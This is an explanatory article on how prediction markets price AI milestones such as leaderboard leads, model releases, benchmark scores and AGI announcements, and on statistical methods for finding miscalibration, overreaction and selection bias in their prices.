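# Prediction Markets on AI Milestones: How They Are Priced and Where They Err

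## What is traded on AI milestones, and what does a price mean?

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Most of the money is bet on sports, but traders also bet on artificial intelligence, such as which company's model will lead a public ranking at the end of the month or when a laboratory will release its next system. Journalists and researchers quote the prices as forecasts. It is still unclear whether these forecasts err in some regular way, for instance because traders give too much weight to the latest product launch. Few people have tested this directly on AI contracts, and most of the evidence comes from racing, sports and elections.

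One contract pays $1 if xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has the top-ranked AI model at any time before January 1, 2027, and nothing otherwise. In April 2026 it stood at 32% on the American exchange Kalshi, according to Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, a page on which a cryptocurrency wallet relays Kalshi's prices. At a rounded price of 30 cents, a buyer gains 70 cents if xAI gets there and loses 30 if it doesn't, while the seller loses 70 or gains 30. Someone who puts the chance at q expects a purchase to bring in 70q − 30(1 − q) = 100q − 30 cents, which is positive when q is above 30% and negative when q is below it. So people who think the event likelier than 30% have a reason to buy, people who think it less likely have a reason to sell, and the price settles where buying and selling balance. This is why people read 30 cents as a probability of roughly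 30%. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) words this more carefully, saying that a 40-cent contract is "meant to represent" a 40% chance.

Cheap contracts have lopsided payoffs. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) describes an 8-cent contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election, which returned 1,150% because he won and would have returned −100% had he lost. A small error in such a price has a large effect on the buyer's expected return. If the true chance is 6%, an 8-cent price is only two percentage points too high, but buyers lose a quarter of their money on average.

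A contract also has more than one price. The last trade price is what someone paid earlier, perhaps much earlier, while a new buyer pays what sellers ask now. Analysts usually use the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, but those offers can be far apart on a thinly traded contract.

### Four kinds of AI question

Leaderboard contracts recur every month. Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, asks which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month. "Best" means first on the text leaderboard of Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes between their answers. On November 24, 2026, Google stood at 97.25% to win that month and Anthropic at 1.45%, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). Kalshi runs a similar contract but has traders pick a model rather than a company, so every listed option can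 lose. In October 2026 all three models listed on Kalshi lost, while Polymarket paid the people who had bought Google.

The xAI contract above pays if the company leads at any time in the year, so contracts on several companies can pay. Their prices can therefore add up to more than 100% without any of them being too high. In April, the prices for OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek added up to 110%. On a month-end contract, where only one company can win, the same total would mean that somebody was overpaying.

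Release-date contracts are bets on whether a laboratory will release a given model by a given day. They can attract money quickly. In December 2025, the technology news outlet The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in the previous week.

A benchmark-threshold contract is a bet on whether a model will reach a given score. Polymarket has one on whether any model will reach an Arena score of at least 1,650 by the end of 2026. Arena scores come from votes rather than a fixed test, but the bet has the same structure. Few people trade it. Struct's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score* showed 71 traders and $5,844 of volume in June, and all five Arena-score thresholds together had drawn about $95,000, according to Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*. By late November the leading model had 1,539 points.

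Finally, traders can bet on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which The Information defines as an AI system as smart as a person. Kalshi's contracts cover when OpenAI will achieve it. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* reported April 2026 prices of 15% for before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. The differences between these prices imply odds of 11% for 2027 and 18% for the two years after that. But the contracts pay out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, so the prices reflect the odds of an announcement, which may or may not match what its systems can do.

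### Where people bet, and how much

Kalshi and Polymarket both take real money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, oversees Kalshi. Polymarket runs two exchanges. The CFTC does not supervise the international one, which Americans can reach only by disguising their location with a VPN. Polymarket opened a regulated American exchange in late 2025, and that exchange's share of the company's volume rose from 4% in January 2026 to 39% in July, according to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026). Kalshi's staff decide the outcomes of its markets, while Polymarket leaves the decision to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

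For studying errors, the data an exchange publishes matter more than who regulates it. Polymarket's public records show the time, price and size of every trade and the accounts on both sides. They also show which account was the maker (the trader whose offer was waiting) and which was the taker (the trader who accepted it). Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used these records to follow 2.48 million accounts through 588 million trades. Kalshi's public data don't allow accounts to be followed in this way. UA.News' *Kalshi institutional trading volume rises 4,124%*, which summarizes a report by Fortune, notes that outsiders cannot tell which trades Kalshi's institutional customers made.

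On Manifold, as on the other two, prices move as people trade, but they trade with play money. Users can write their own questions, which the real-money exchanges don't allow, so Manifold carries questions that no exchange would list. In December 2025 its traders gave AGI about even odds of arriving before 2036.

Metaculus users enter probabilities rather than buying or selling anything, so the site is not a market and has no prices. It publishes a combined forecast and scores users once the outcome is known. Wealth gives a user no extra influence over the forecast. In a long assessment for Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus tried to compare the accuracy of Metaculus and Manifold with that of the real-money exchanges, but gave up because too few of their questions overlapped.

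Combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket grew from $2.0 billion in July 2025 to $53.0 billion in July 2026, about four-fifths of it on sports. AI markets contributed little to this growth. The table below compares Pew Research Center's monthly totals with DeFi Rate's volumes for the month-end leaderboard contracts on both exchanges.

| Contract month | All trading | Month-end AI leaderboard contracts | AI leaderboard share |
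|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $2.0 billion | $7.8 million | 0.39% |
| December 2025 | $12.0 billion | $36.8 million | 0.31% |
| April 2026 | $25.1 billion | $22.5 million | 0.09% |
| July 2026 | $53.0 billion | $9.9 million | 0.02% |
| August 2026 | $47 billion | $3.4 million | 0.01% |

The shares are approximate because a December contract can begin trading before December, and they exclude contracts on release dates, AGI and other AI topics. Using a broader measure, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe find that the whole "Tech" category, which may include more than AI, accounted for 1.1% of the money buyers paid on Polymarket between November 2022 and March 2026. By either measure, AI is a small part of the business. The leaderboard contracts have shrunk in dollars as well as in share, with the October 2026 pair drawing $4.3 million.

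Volume figures can overstate how much money was spent. Kalshi counts each contract at its $1 face value, so spending $10 on one-cent contracts adds $1,000 to the total. Something similar seems to affect the figures for Polymarket. Pew's monthly numbers add up to about $68 billion from July 2024 to March 2026, whereas Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe add up what buyers paid over a longer period and get $24.6 billion. This may also explain why, in PolymarketScan's figures for *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?*, Microsoft had the largest share of the volume, $8.7 million of $31.1 million, although Google won.

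The small size of the AI contracts may affect their accuracy, depending on how long they run. The assessment in Asterisk found that heavier trading went with better accuracy among markets that lasted 90 days or more, but found no statistically significant relationship among shorter ones. Its harsher criticism is that the AI contracts are of little use, because Arena counts votes instead of scoring tasks and the deadlines come too soon to guide a decision. That criticism is fair, but the contracts can still be used to study error, and in some ways they suit that purpose well because they recur every month with nearly the same wording.

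### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome is very weak evidence about whether a probability was right, since a 30-cent price may have been correct even if the contract pays out. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, can be checked across many contracts. Of a hundred contracts priced at 30 cents, about thirty should pay out.

The natural comparison for a price is the base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. In Polymarket's leaderboard contract, Google won six months in a row from August 2025, Anthropic won the next eight, and Google won again in October 2026. The previous month's winner therefore won again in 12 of 14 cases, or 86%. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI could have done fairly well by quoting that figure each month, but it is unreliable because the record includes only two changes of leader.

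The Brier score is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better. For example, suppose a forecaster gives 90% to Google keeping the lead, and it does; 60% to a model coming out by Friday, and it doesn't; and 10% to a record score by December, and no model reaches it. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.01, so the Brier score is 0.127. One of the three events happened, so the base rate is a third, and giving that probability every time would have scored 0.222. The Brier skill score measures the improvement over always giving the base rate, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no improvement. This forecaster's is 1 − 0.127/0.222, or about 0.43.

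Nearly all of the error came from the 60% forecast for the model that failed to appear by Friday. Three questions are too few to show whether that forecast was bad or just unlucky. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a good Brier score. Someone who states the base rate every time is perfectly calibrated if the rate holds, but their forecasts give no information about which events will happen.

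### Whose probability is it?

The economist Charles Manski objected to saying that "the market thinks 30%." *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) shows that, in a simple model that isn't absurd, the price only loosely constrains the traders' average belief.

His traders have fixed budgets and care only about expected profit, so each puts her entire budget on Yes if she thinks the chance is above the price, and on No if she thinks it is below. At a price of 30 cents, each Yes contract is matched with a No contract that costs 70 cents, so 30% of the money must be on Yes. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, then 30% of traders believe the chance is above 30% and the rest believe it is below, which puts the price at the 70th percentile of traders' beliefs. In general, the price π satisfies π = P(q > π), where q is a trader's belief.

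The average belief can therefore vary widely at the same price. At a price of 30 cents, if the 70% who bet on No think the event impossible and the 30% who bet on Yes put its probability just over 30%, the average belief is about 0.3 × 0.30, or 9%. If the No bettors instead put the probability just under 30% and the Yes bettors are certain, the average is about 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 1, or 51%. Manski derives the general bounds: at a price of π, the average belief can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π². This range is widest at 50 cents, where it runs from 25% to 75%, and narrows toward 0 and 1. Google's price of 97.25% in November would imply an average belief between about 94.6% and 99.9%.

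Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that real people don't stake everything on a slight disagreement with the price. If traders have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them wherever they start, a trader with wealth y and belief q buys y(q − π)/(π(1 − π)) contracts at price π. The stake is proportional to the gap between belief and price. Because purchases must equal sales, the gaps above the price must cancel the gaps below it, which happens only when the price equals the average belief. With other common attitudes to risk, and beliefs spread over ten percentage points, they found that the price usually stays within about a point of the average. Manski's assumption that traders bet everything gave the most extreme results of any case they tried.

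Price matches average belief only under narrow conditions. In *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, He and Treich (2017) proved that logarithmic utility is the only kind for which the two are equal however beliefs are distributed. They also assumed that traders are equally wealthy. If the optimists have more money, the price rises above the average belief. Traders must also have no other financial stake in the event. Suppose each has $100 and stands to gain another $20 elsewhere if the event happens, perhaps through shares in the company concerned. They will want to sell the contract as insurance, which lowers the price. By He and Treich's formula, an average belief of 30% then gives a price of about 26 cents.

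For most AI contracts, the answer from Wolfers and Zitzewitz seems more useful, and a price of 30 cents can be read as an average opinion of about 30%. That reading is less safe for AGI contracts, where opinions probably spread over far more than ten points, and for very low-priced contracts, where a gap of a point or two is a large part of the price. Even when a price measures the average opinion accurately, that opinion can be wrong, and whether traders' opinions about AI are wrong in a predictable way is a separate question.

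Prices could run persistently too high or too low on how soon milestones arrive. Traders could also overprice longshots. According to UA.News, Eric Zitzewitz, who co-wrote that reply to Manski, says Kalshi's institutional customers include traders who profit when the public overestimates unlikely outcomes, and AI questions offer many such outcomes to buy. Or traders could give too much weight to news. The xAI contract fell from 32% in April to 23% in June, when Solflare showed Meta ahead of it at 28%. Events in between may have justified that drop. It was an overreaction only if similar moves tend, on average, to be partly reversed later, and two prices for one contract aren't enough to establish that.

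## How can a mispriced market be told from an unlucky one?

When an 8-cent contract pays out, that one result cannot show whether the price was too low or an 8% chance came up. Luck also affects groups of contracts. If 100 unrelated contracts are correctly priced at 30 cents, about 30 should pay out, but any number from 21 to 39 is within two standard errors and would be unremarkable. The number would usually fall in that range even if the contracts were overpriced and the true chance was 25%.

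So the evidence has to come from many contracts, and researchers have several ways of combining them, not all of which test for the same fault. Prices can be wrong on average, or right on average but too volatile, and a test for one fault can miss the other completely. This matters for AI contracts because the usual suspicion is that traders overreact to the latest news, and an ordinary calibration check doesn't test for that.

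### Fitting a correction to the prices

If prices are wrong in some regular way, it should be possible to estimate the correction. Logistic recalibration does this with two numbers. It first turns each price p into log odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50 cents, positive above it and negative below. It then finds the values of a and b that best fit the outcomes in

logit P(yes) = a + b · logit(price).

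If a is 0 and b is 1, the prices need no correction. The number b is the recalibration slope, and when a is 0 the formula raises the odds to the power b. For example, a price of 70 cents implies odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33 to 1. If b is 1.5, the corrected odds are 3.56 to 1, which is a probability of 3.56/4.56, or about 78%. By the same arithmetic, a 30-cent contract has a 22% chance and a 10-cent contract 3.6%, while a 50-cent contract stays at 50%. Prices in such a market are too close to 50%, so favorites are too cheap and longshots too expensive. A slope below 1 means the reverse. If b is 0.7, the 70-cent contract has only a 64% chance.

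The intercept a shifts every probability in one direction. If traders always expected AI milestones too soon, contracts on early arrival would pay out less often than their prices implied at every level, and a would be negative. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fits a and the slope b to trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and warns that the slope is easy to interpret only when the intercept is near zero. If b is again 1.5 but a is −0.5, a 70-cent contract has a 68% chance because the two errors almost cancel, and someone who looked only at the slope would wrongly correct it to 78%. At 30 cents, both errors make the price too high, and the true chance is about 15%.

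A single fit can also average out errors that run in opposite directions. Le's political contracts had a slope of 0.93 between one and three hours before they closed, close to the ideal slope of 1. But that figure combined Electoral College contracts, with a slope of 1.81, and contracts on the Biden administration, with a slope of −0.14, meaning that higher prices went with fewer payouts. Calibration can also change over a contract's life. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that sports prices on Kalshi were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle and well off near the end.

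Recalibration is least useful for near-certainties and longshots, which make up much of what people trade on AI. Log odds change very fast near 0 and 1, so a one-cent change in price can dominate the fit. Le therefore drops trades below 5 cents and above 95. That rule would exclude both Google's price (97.25%) and Anthropic's (1.45%) in November's leaderboard contract.

### What the buyers earned

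Researchers can also calculate how much money buyers made or lost. The return on a purchase at price p is (y − p)/p, where y is 1 if the contract pays and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, the expected return is (q − p)/p. Because the error is divided by the price, buyers of a contract overpriced by two cents lose an average of 25% of their money at 8 cents, but only 4% at 50 cents and about 2% at 92 cents. Researchers therefore sort purchases into price bands and calculate each band's return separately.

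Dividing by a small price also makes returns on cheap contracts noisy. The return on an 8-cent contract has a standard deviation of about 340%, so it takes roughly 740 unrelated contracts for a true average loss of 25% to reach twice its standard error. Even a huge dataset can still leave the estimate imprecise, because purchases tied to the same event tend to win or lose together. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimated an average loss per dollar of 19% from 100.7 million Polymarket purchases below 10 cents, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 47% loss to an 8% gain.

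The same contracts can look overpriced when judged by their average return but underpriced when their average payout rate is compared with their average price. Suppose half of a sample consists of 1-cent contracts with a true chance of 0.5%, and the other half of 9-cent contracts with a true chance of 10%. The cheaper contracts lose 50% on average and the others gain 11%, so the average return is about −19%. Yet the sample as a whole pays out a quarter of a percentage point more often than its prices imply. Similarly, when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave every contract in the Polymarket data equal weight, longshots lost money on average although their average payout rate was slightly above their average price.

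These returns also assume that the buyer held the contract to the end. Many sell earlier, so the figures measure the price rather than what buyers actually earned. They leave out fees and don't adjust for how long the money was tied up. That adjustment is minor for a month-end leaderboard contract but not for an AGI contract that runs to 2030.

### Skill is not the same as calibration

The benchmark for the Brier skill score is a forecaster who always states the base rate. Call that rate r. Someone who always states r has a squared error of (1 − r)² on the share r of events that happen and r² on the rest, which averages out at r(1 − r). The skill score is therefore

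Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score)/(r(1 − r)).

It is useful for checking whether prices carry any information, but much less so for finding mispricing. Le divides the Brier score into parts in a way that shows why:

Brier score = miscalibration − sorting + r(1 − r).

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the price in each band and the share of contracts in that band that paid. Sorting is the average squared gap between that share and the overall base rate, so it is large when prices separate likely events from unlikely ones. (Forecasters usually call sorting "resolution", though it has nothing to do with deciding a contract's outcome.) The skill score is then (sorting − miscalibration)/(r(1 − r)), so a market that sorts events well can score well despite considerable miscalibration. Political contracts on Kalshi were by far the worst calibrated of Le's six subjects but had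 the best Brier score, 0.119, against 0.185 for sports. Le's figures give skill scores of about 0.51 for politics and 0.25 for sports, because the political prices sorted events better.

The base rate can also be too easy to beat. Suppose a monthly leaderboard question lists ten companies, each with a base rate of 10%, so that r(1 − r) is 0.09. A forecaster who knows nothing about AI gives last month's winner 86%, the rate at which leaders on Polymarket's contract have kept their place, and divides the remaining 14% equally among the others. Over the 14 cases on record, her Brier score would be about 0.026 and her skill score about 0.71. These scores are slightly too favorable because the 86% comes from the same months. Even so, a leaderboard market with a skill score of 0.7 may reflect nothing more than who won last time, so her forecast is a better benchmark for it than the base rate.

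### Forecasts of a date or a score

Some questions have answers on a scale, such as the date of a release or the top Arena score at the end of the year. A forecaster can answer these with a distribution that states how likely each range of dates or scores is. An analyst can check a set of such forecasts by finding where each outcome fell in its distribution. If the forecaster put 35% of the probability on dates before the actual one, the outcome's position, which statisticians call the probability integral transform, is 0.35. For a well-calibrated forecaster, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1, because outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution a tenth of the time.

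The shape of any unevenness shows how the forecasts were wrong. On date questions, a pile of positions near 0 means that events came sooner than forecast, and a pile near 1 means that they came later. Piles at both ends mean that the distributions were too narrow, and a hump in the middle means that they were too wide. A set of contracts with different deadlines allows a rougher version of the test. In April, Kalshi's prices for an OpenAI announcement of AGI were 0.15 for before 2027 and 0.26 for before 2028, so an announcement during 2027 would have a position somewhere between those two numbers.

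A forecaster who gives the same broad historical distribution every time can achieve even spacing, so it doesn't prove insight. Checking for even spacing also takes many questions. With 20, each quarter of the range should hold five outcomes on average, but any number from two to eight would be unremarkable.

Date questions have a further problem that is serious for AI. Suppose forecasters gave 100 milestones even odds of arriving within three years, and their forecasts were perfectly calibrated. After one year, the only milestones with known dates are the ones that came early. All of these arrived before the three-year median, so the forecasters seem to have underestimated the pace of progress. A fair test has to include the milestones that haven't arrived, for example by comparing the share of all 100 that came in the first year with the share forecast for that year. Questions about a score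 on a fixed date avoid this problem because they all resolve together.

### A test for overreaction

All the tests so far compare forecasts with outcomes and ignore how the forecasts changed. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a forecaster who forgets everything except the latest piece of evidence but interprets that piece correctly. Her forecasts swing back and forth without ever settling, yet they are well calibrated because each one is right given the little she remembers. Traders in AI markets are accused of a similar error, which a calibration check would not detect.

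The direct way to detect an overreaction is to compare how far the price moved with how far it should have moved. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) does this for basketball by measuring Kalshi's price changes during games against changes in a win probability that a statistical model calculates from the play. It is hard to see an equivalent benchmark for the launch of an AI model. Augenblick and Rabin's test doesn't require one because it uses only the prices.

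The test compares movement, which is the sum of the squared price changes, with uncertainty, which is p(1 − p) for a price of p dollars. Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when the price is 50 cents, and falls to zero when the outcome is known. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If she expected her forecast to rise, she would raise it now, so her present forecast equals her next one averaged over all the news that might come.

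Now let the forecast go from p to p′. Movement is (p′ − p)², and the fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′). Subtracting the fall from the movement and simplifying leaves

(2p − 1)(p − p′).

She knows the first factor before the news arrives, and the second averages zero, so the difference averages zero at every step and therefore over any number of steps. A resolved contract has no uncertainty left, so its expected total movement equals its starting uncertainty, which is 0.25 for a contract that begins at 50 cents and 0.16 for one that begins at 20.

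Take a contract whose price goes from 0.20 to 0.50, then to 0.30, then to 0. Movement is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.22, while uncertainty fell from 0.16 to 0, so the price moved more than the average for its starting point. It is tempting to call this an overreaction to whatever took the price to 50 cents, but a perfectly rational market can produce the same path. Suppose the contract is on whether a laboratory will release a model this month. There is a 60% chance that the laboratory rules it out, which takes the price straight to zero, and a 40% chance of a leak that takes it to 50 cents. After a leak, further news takes the price to 30 or 70 cents with equal probability, and each of those prices is then correct. The possible paths are these:

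| Path | Chance | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0 | 60% | 0.04 |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.30, 0 | 14% | 0.22 |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 1 | 14% | 0.22 |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.30, 1 | 6% | 0.62 |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0 | 6% | 0.62 |

The probability-weighted average of the movements is exactly 0.16. This market moves more than that four times in ten, even though none of its traders has made a mistake. Evidence of overreaction therefore has to come from an average over many price paths. An analyst who selects the contracts with the most volatile prices will find apparent overreaction in any market.

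Overreaction raises the average because it pulls forecasts toward 50%. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster at 20% who is about to see a signal that is right four times in five. A rational forecaster would go to 50% on good news and to about 6% on bad news, which average 20% when weighted by their probabilities. A forecaster who treats the signal as twice as strong as it is would go to 80% or to 1.5%. Her error is far larger on good news, so her average forecast after the signal is about 27%. Her expected movement is 0.138, but her expected fall in uncertainty is only 0.098.

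The test can't distinguish someone who reads too much into the news from someone who reads it correctly but gives too little weight to what she knew before, because both change their estimates too much. This hardly matters if the question is whether traders overweight recent developments, since both mistakes count. Two other limits matter more. When the price is exactly 50 cents, 2p − 1 is zero, so the next change adds nothing to the measured excess, however irrational it is. The test also misses prices that start out wrong and then move sensibly, an error that calibration tests can catch. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, forecasters who began at 60% when the right figure was 50% failed the movement test no more often than rational ones.

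A single price path is strong evidence of mispricing only in extreme cases. For a contract that starts at 50 cents, a rational market has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69, where movement is the sum of squared price changes in dollars. Each swing between 30 and 70 cents adds 0.16, so passing 2.69 would take 17 of them. Low movement on a single path does not show mispricing, because a rationally priced contract can rise a little each day as a deadline approaches and no bad news comes.

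With many paths, the test becomes an ordinary check of whether the average excess differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when total movement across the sample is at least 3. That means about 12 contracts that start at 50 cents, 19 that start at 20 cents, or more than 100 that start at 3 cents. Even then the test may miss a fault. When they simulated forecasters who gave each signal 1.2 times its proper weight, it detected the fault in 10% of samples with 10 paths, 23% of samples with 30 and 62% of samples with 100. The more familiar test, which checks whether a rise tends to precede a fall, detected it in only 14% of samples with 100 paths. That test may do better where traders overreact and correct themselves on a regular schedule.

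Thin trading biases the result upward. If a contract worth a steady 30 cents trades alternately at 28 and 32 cents, as sellers and buyers take turns accepting the waiting offers, each jump adds 0.0016. A hundred jumps add 0.16, as much as a 20-cent contract should move over its life. Augenblick and Rabin therefore kept only one trade a minute in their sports data. Removing the smallest trades as well cut the measured excess from 4.6% to 1.2%. The problem could be much worse on an AI contract with 71 traders, which is another reason to prefer the midpoint to the last trade price.

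Errors can also cancel out in a total. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point out that prices may move too much when the outcome is far off and too little when it is near, so they compare price movement with the fall in uncertainty separately at each distance from the end. They also note that market prices reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs, so a price can move too much even when beliefs don't.

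### Traps in the AI data

The most obvious problem is that few AI questions have resolved. In Polymarket's leaderboard contract, the previous month's winner kept first place in 12 of 14 months. If the market had priced that outcome at 85 cents every time, its prices would look accurate. But if the true chance had been only 70%, the leader would still have won at least 12 of 14 times with a probability of about one in six. Fourteen months of results are too few to distinguish an accurate price from one that is 15 points too high.

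Adding other AI contracts helps less than their number suggests, because many depend on the same event. Suppose xAI released a model that entered Arena in first place with 1,660 points. The release would settle the year-long xAI contract, every Arena threshold up to 1,650, and any contracts on the model's release date. If it came late in the month, it would probably also decide the leaderboard contracts on both exchanges. Counting each contract separately would then record a dozen or more errors for traders who had simply failed to foresee one release. If the errors on n contracts have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) unrelated contracts. At a correlation of 0.5, fifty contracts carry about as much information as two unrelated ones.

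The usual remedy is to treat all the contracts on one event as a single cluster when calculating the margin of error. When Le did this for Kalshi, the standard errors were roughly 50 times as large as those that treat every trade as independent, equivalent to having 1/2,500 of the data. For AI markets, this may still understate the margin of error. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe count 4,308 traded contracts in Polymarket's Tech category, which the exchange groups under 1,016 headings, but a single release can settle contracts under several headings. Grouping by release would be safer, but someone would have to judge which contracts each release decided.

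A subtler problem is look-ahead selection, which means choosing contracts or prices using information that nobody had at the time. It's easy to do by accident. Imagine 100 contracts, all correctly priced at 30 cents, on whether various models will come out by December 31. A contract can resolve Yes as soon as its model appears, but it can't resolve No until the deadline. If the 30 releases are spread evenly over the year, 15 contracts will have resolved by the end of June, all of them Yes. A researcher who scores the resolved contracts in July will find that every contract priced at 30 cents resolved Yes, and wrongly conclude that the market badly underestimated AI progress. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe note a version of this problem in their own data, which end in March 2026, because recent purchases enter their returns only if the market resolved quickly. By then, outcomes were known for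 90.5% of the money spent in the Tech category, compared with 98.2% in Crypto.

Taking each price "one week before resolution" has the same flaw, because nobody knew in advance which week that would be for a release contract. Counting back from the scheduled deadline avoids this flaw, as long as contracts that ended early stay in the sample. Choosing contracts by their final trading volume is also risky, and Augenblick and Rabin avoid it, since a contract may attract trading because its price moved a lot. The AI contracts that people remember and write about have usually been selected in the same way.

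Finally, the result can depend on how contracts are weighted. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshots on Polymarket lost 6.3% when each contract had equal weight, but gained 4.1% when each group of related contracts had equal weight. Le's slopes for political contracts were on average 0.33 higher when large trades counted for more. No weighting is correct for every purpose. Weighting by dollars measures the return on the money traded, but in AI markets a handful of popular contracts can determine the result. Weighting contracts equally gives a question with twenty listed companies twenty times the influence of a simple yes-or-no question. Weighting by event comes closest to measuring how traders do on a typical question, but it leaves the smallest sample. Because there are so few AI events, a bias that appears under only one of these weightings is weak evidence about how traders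 price AI.

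## How accurate have AI forecasts been, and in which direction have they erred?

Most of the scored AI questions come from Manifold, where people trade with play money. Expertium's *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026) covers the site's resolved yes-or-no markets. Of the 4,215 tagged AI, 31.8% resolved yes. A forecaster who knew that rate in advance and always forecast it would have had a Brier score of about 0.217. Three days after a market opened, traders' prices scored about 0.18, which is a Brier skill score (the improvement over forecasting the base rate) of 0.165. The skill score rose to 0.312 halfway through a market's life and 0.637 three days before its end, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.15 and 0.08.

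For comparison, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score 0.18 if every question had a 24% or 76% chance of resolving yes, and 0.08 if every chance were 9% or 91%. So a new AI market gave readers some information, but not much.

| Manifold tag | Markets | Resolved yes | Skill, early | Skill, midway | Skill, late | Brier, early | Brier, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 6,584 | 34.9% | 0.227 | 0.375 | 0.670 | 0.176 | 0.075 |
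| Sports | 3,412 | 41.3% | 0.169 | 0.287 | 0.517 | 0.201 | 0.117 |
| AI | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 | 0.181 | 0.079 |
| ChatGPT | 333 | 36.6% | 0.305 | 0.403 | 0.671 | 0.161 | 0.076 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 33.6% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 | 0.172 | 0.071 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 | 0.196 | 0.086 |
| AI impacts | 393 | 30.5% | 0.127 | 0.308 | 0.587 | 0.185 | 0.088 |
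| Large language models | 316 | 33.5% | 0.113 | 0.323 | 0.667 | 0.198 | 0.074 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24.4% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 | 0.164 | 0.063 |

AI prices began with about as much skill as sports prices and less than political prices, but by the end they had nearly as much skill as political prices. This is likely because a question about whether a laboratory will release a model by Friday is often close to settled by Tuesday, whereas a game stays uncertain until the teams play it.

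Expertium was puzzled that ChatGPT came near the top of the 100 topics in the study and AI safety near the bottom. The gap is partly due to base rates. The two tags have almost the same early Brier scores, 0.161 and 0.164, but only a quarter of the AI safety questions resolved yes, so someone who just quoted that base rate would have done well on them. Several of these tags also cover only a few hundred markets, and one market can carry more than one tag, so the smaller gaps in the table may mean nothing.

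None of these scores shows whether traders in AI markets guessed too high or too low. Across Manifold as a whole, not just its AI markets, the study found that early prices were on average about 8 percentage points higher than the share of markets that resolved yes. The gap shrank to 6 points midway and 1 point near the end. Some of it probably comes from 6,082 markets on people's New Year's resolutions for 2024. Only 16% of these resolved yes, and their early prices were less accurate than the base rate. But *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, an earlier critique, had already criticized the site for a bias toward yes.

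Even if AI markets shared the whole 8-point tilt, it would explain little of their early weakness. A constant error of 0.08 adds 0.08², or 0.0064, to the Brier score, so removing it would raise the early skill score for AI from 0.165 to only about 0.195. The larger problem is that new prices don't separate the questions that will resolve yes from those that won't.

The way the study selected markets is also flawed. Expertium kept only those that lasted at least seven days and attracted at least three traders, and a reader pointed out that nobody could have known either fact when the early prices were current. The seven-day rule could produce some of the tilt by itself, because it removes markets that end early, and those tend to resolve yes. But the study also leaves out markets that are still open, often ones where the event hasn't happened, which has the opposite effect, so the net effect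 is hard to guess.

Expertium accepted the criticism and tried to redo the analysis, but found that Manifold overwrites a market's closing date when the market resolves early. Expertium then announced that the post would be hidden, and no corrected version seems to have followed. The early scores are the most reliable of the three sets, because the other two count from an end date that nobody knew in advance.

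### Experts and superforecasters

In surveys, specialists have mostly underestimated AI test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). Late in 2025 it asked them how well the best model would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed.

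The experts' forecast was too low by only about three problems, though that sounds like a miss of several years. A reader of the institute's post noted that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a forecast of 14% amounts to about two. When the institute asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The question also counts the highest score that any model reaches, so every new model and every new batch of problems is another chance at a high score, whether or not it comes from luck.

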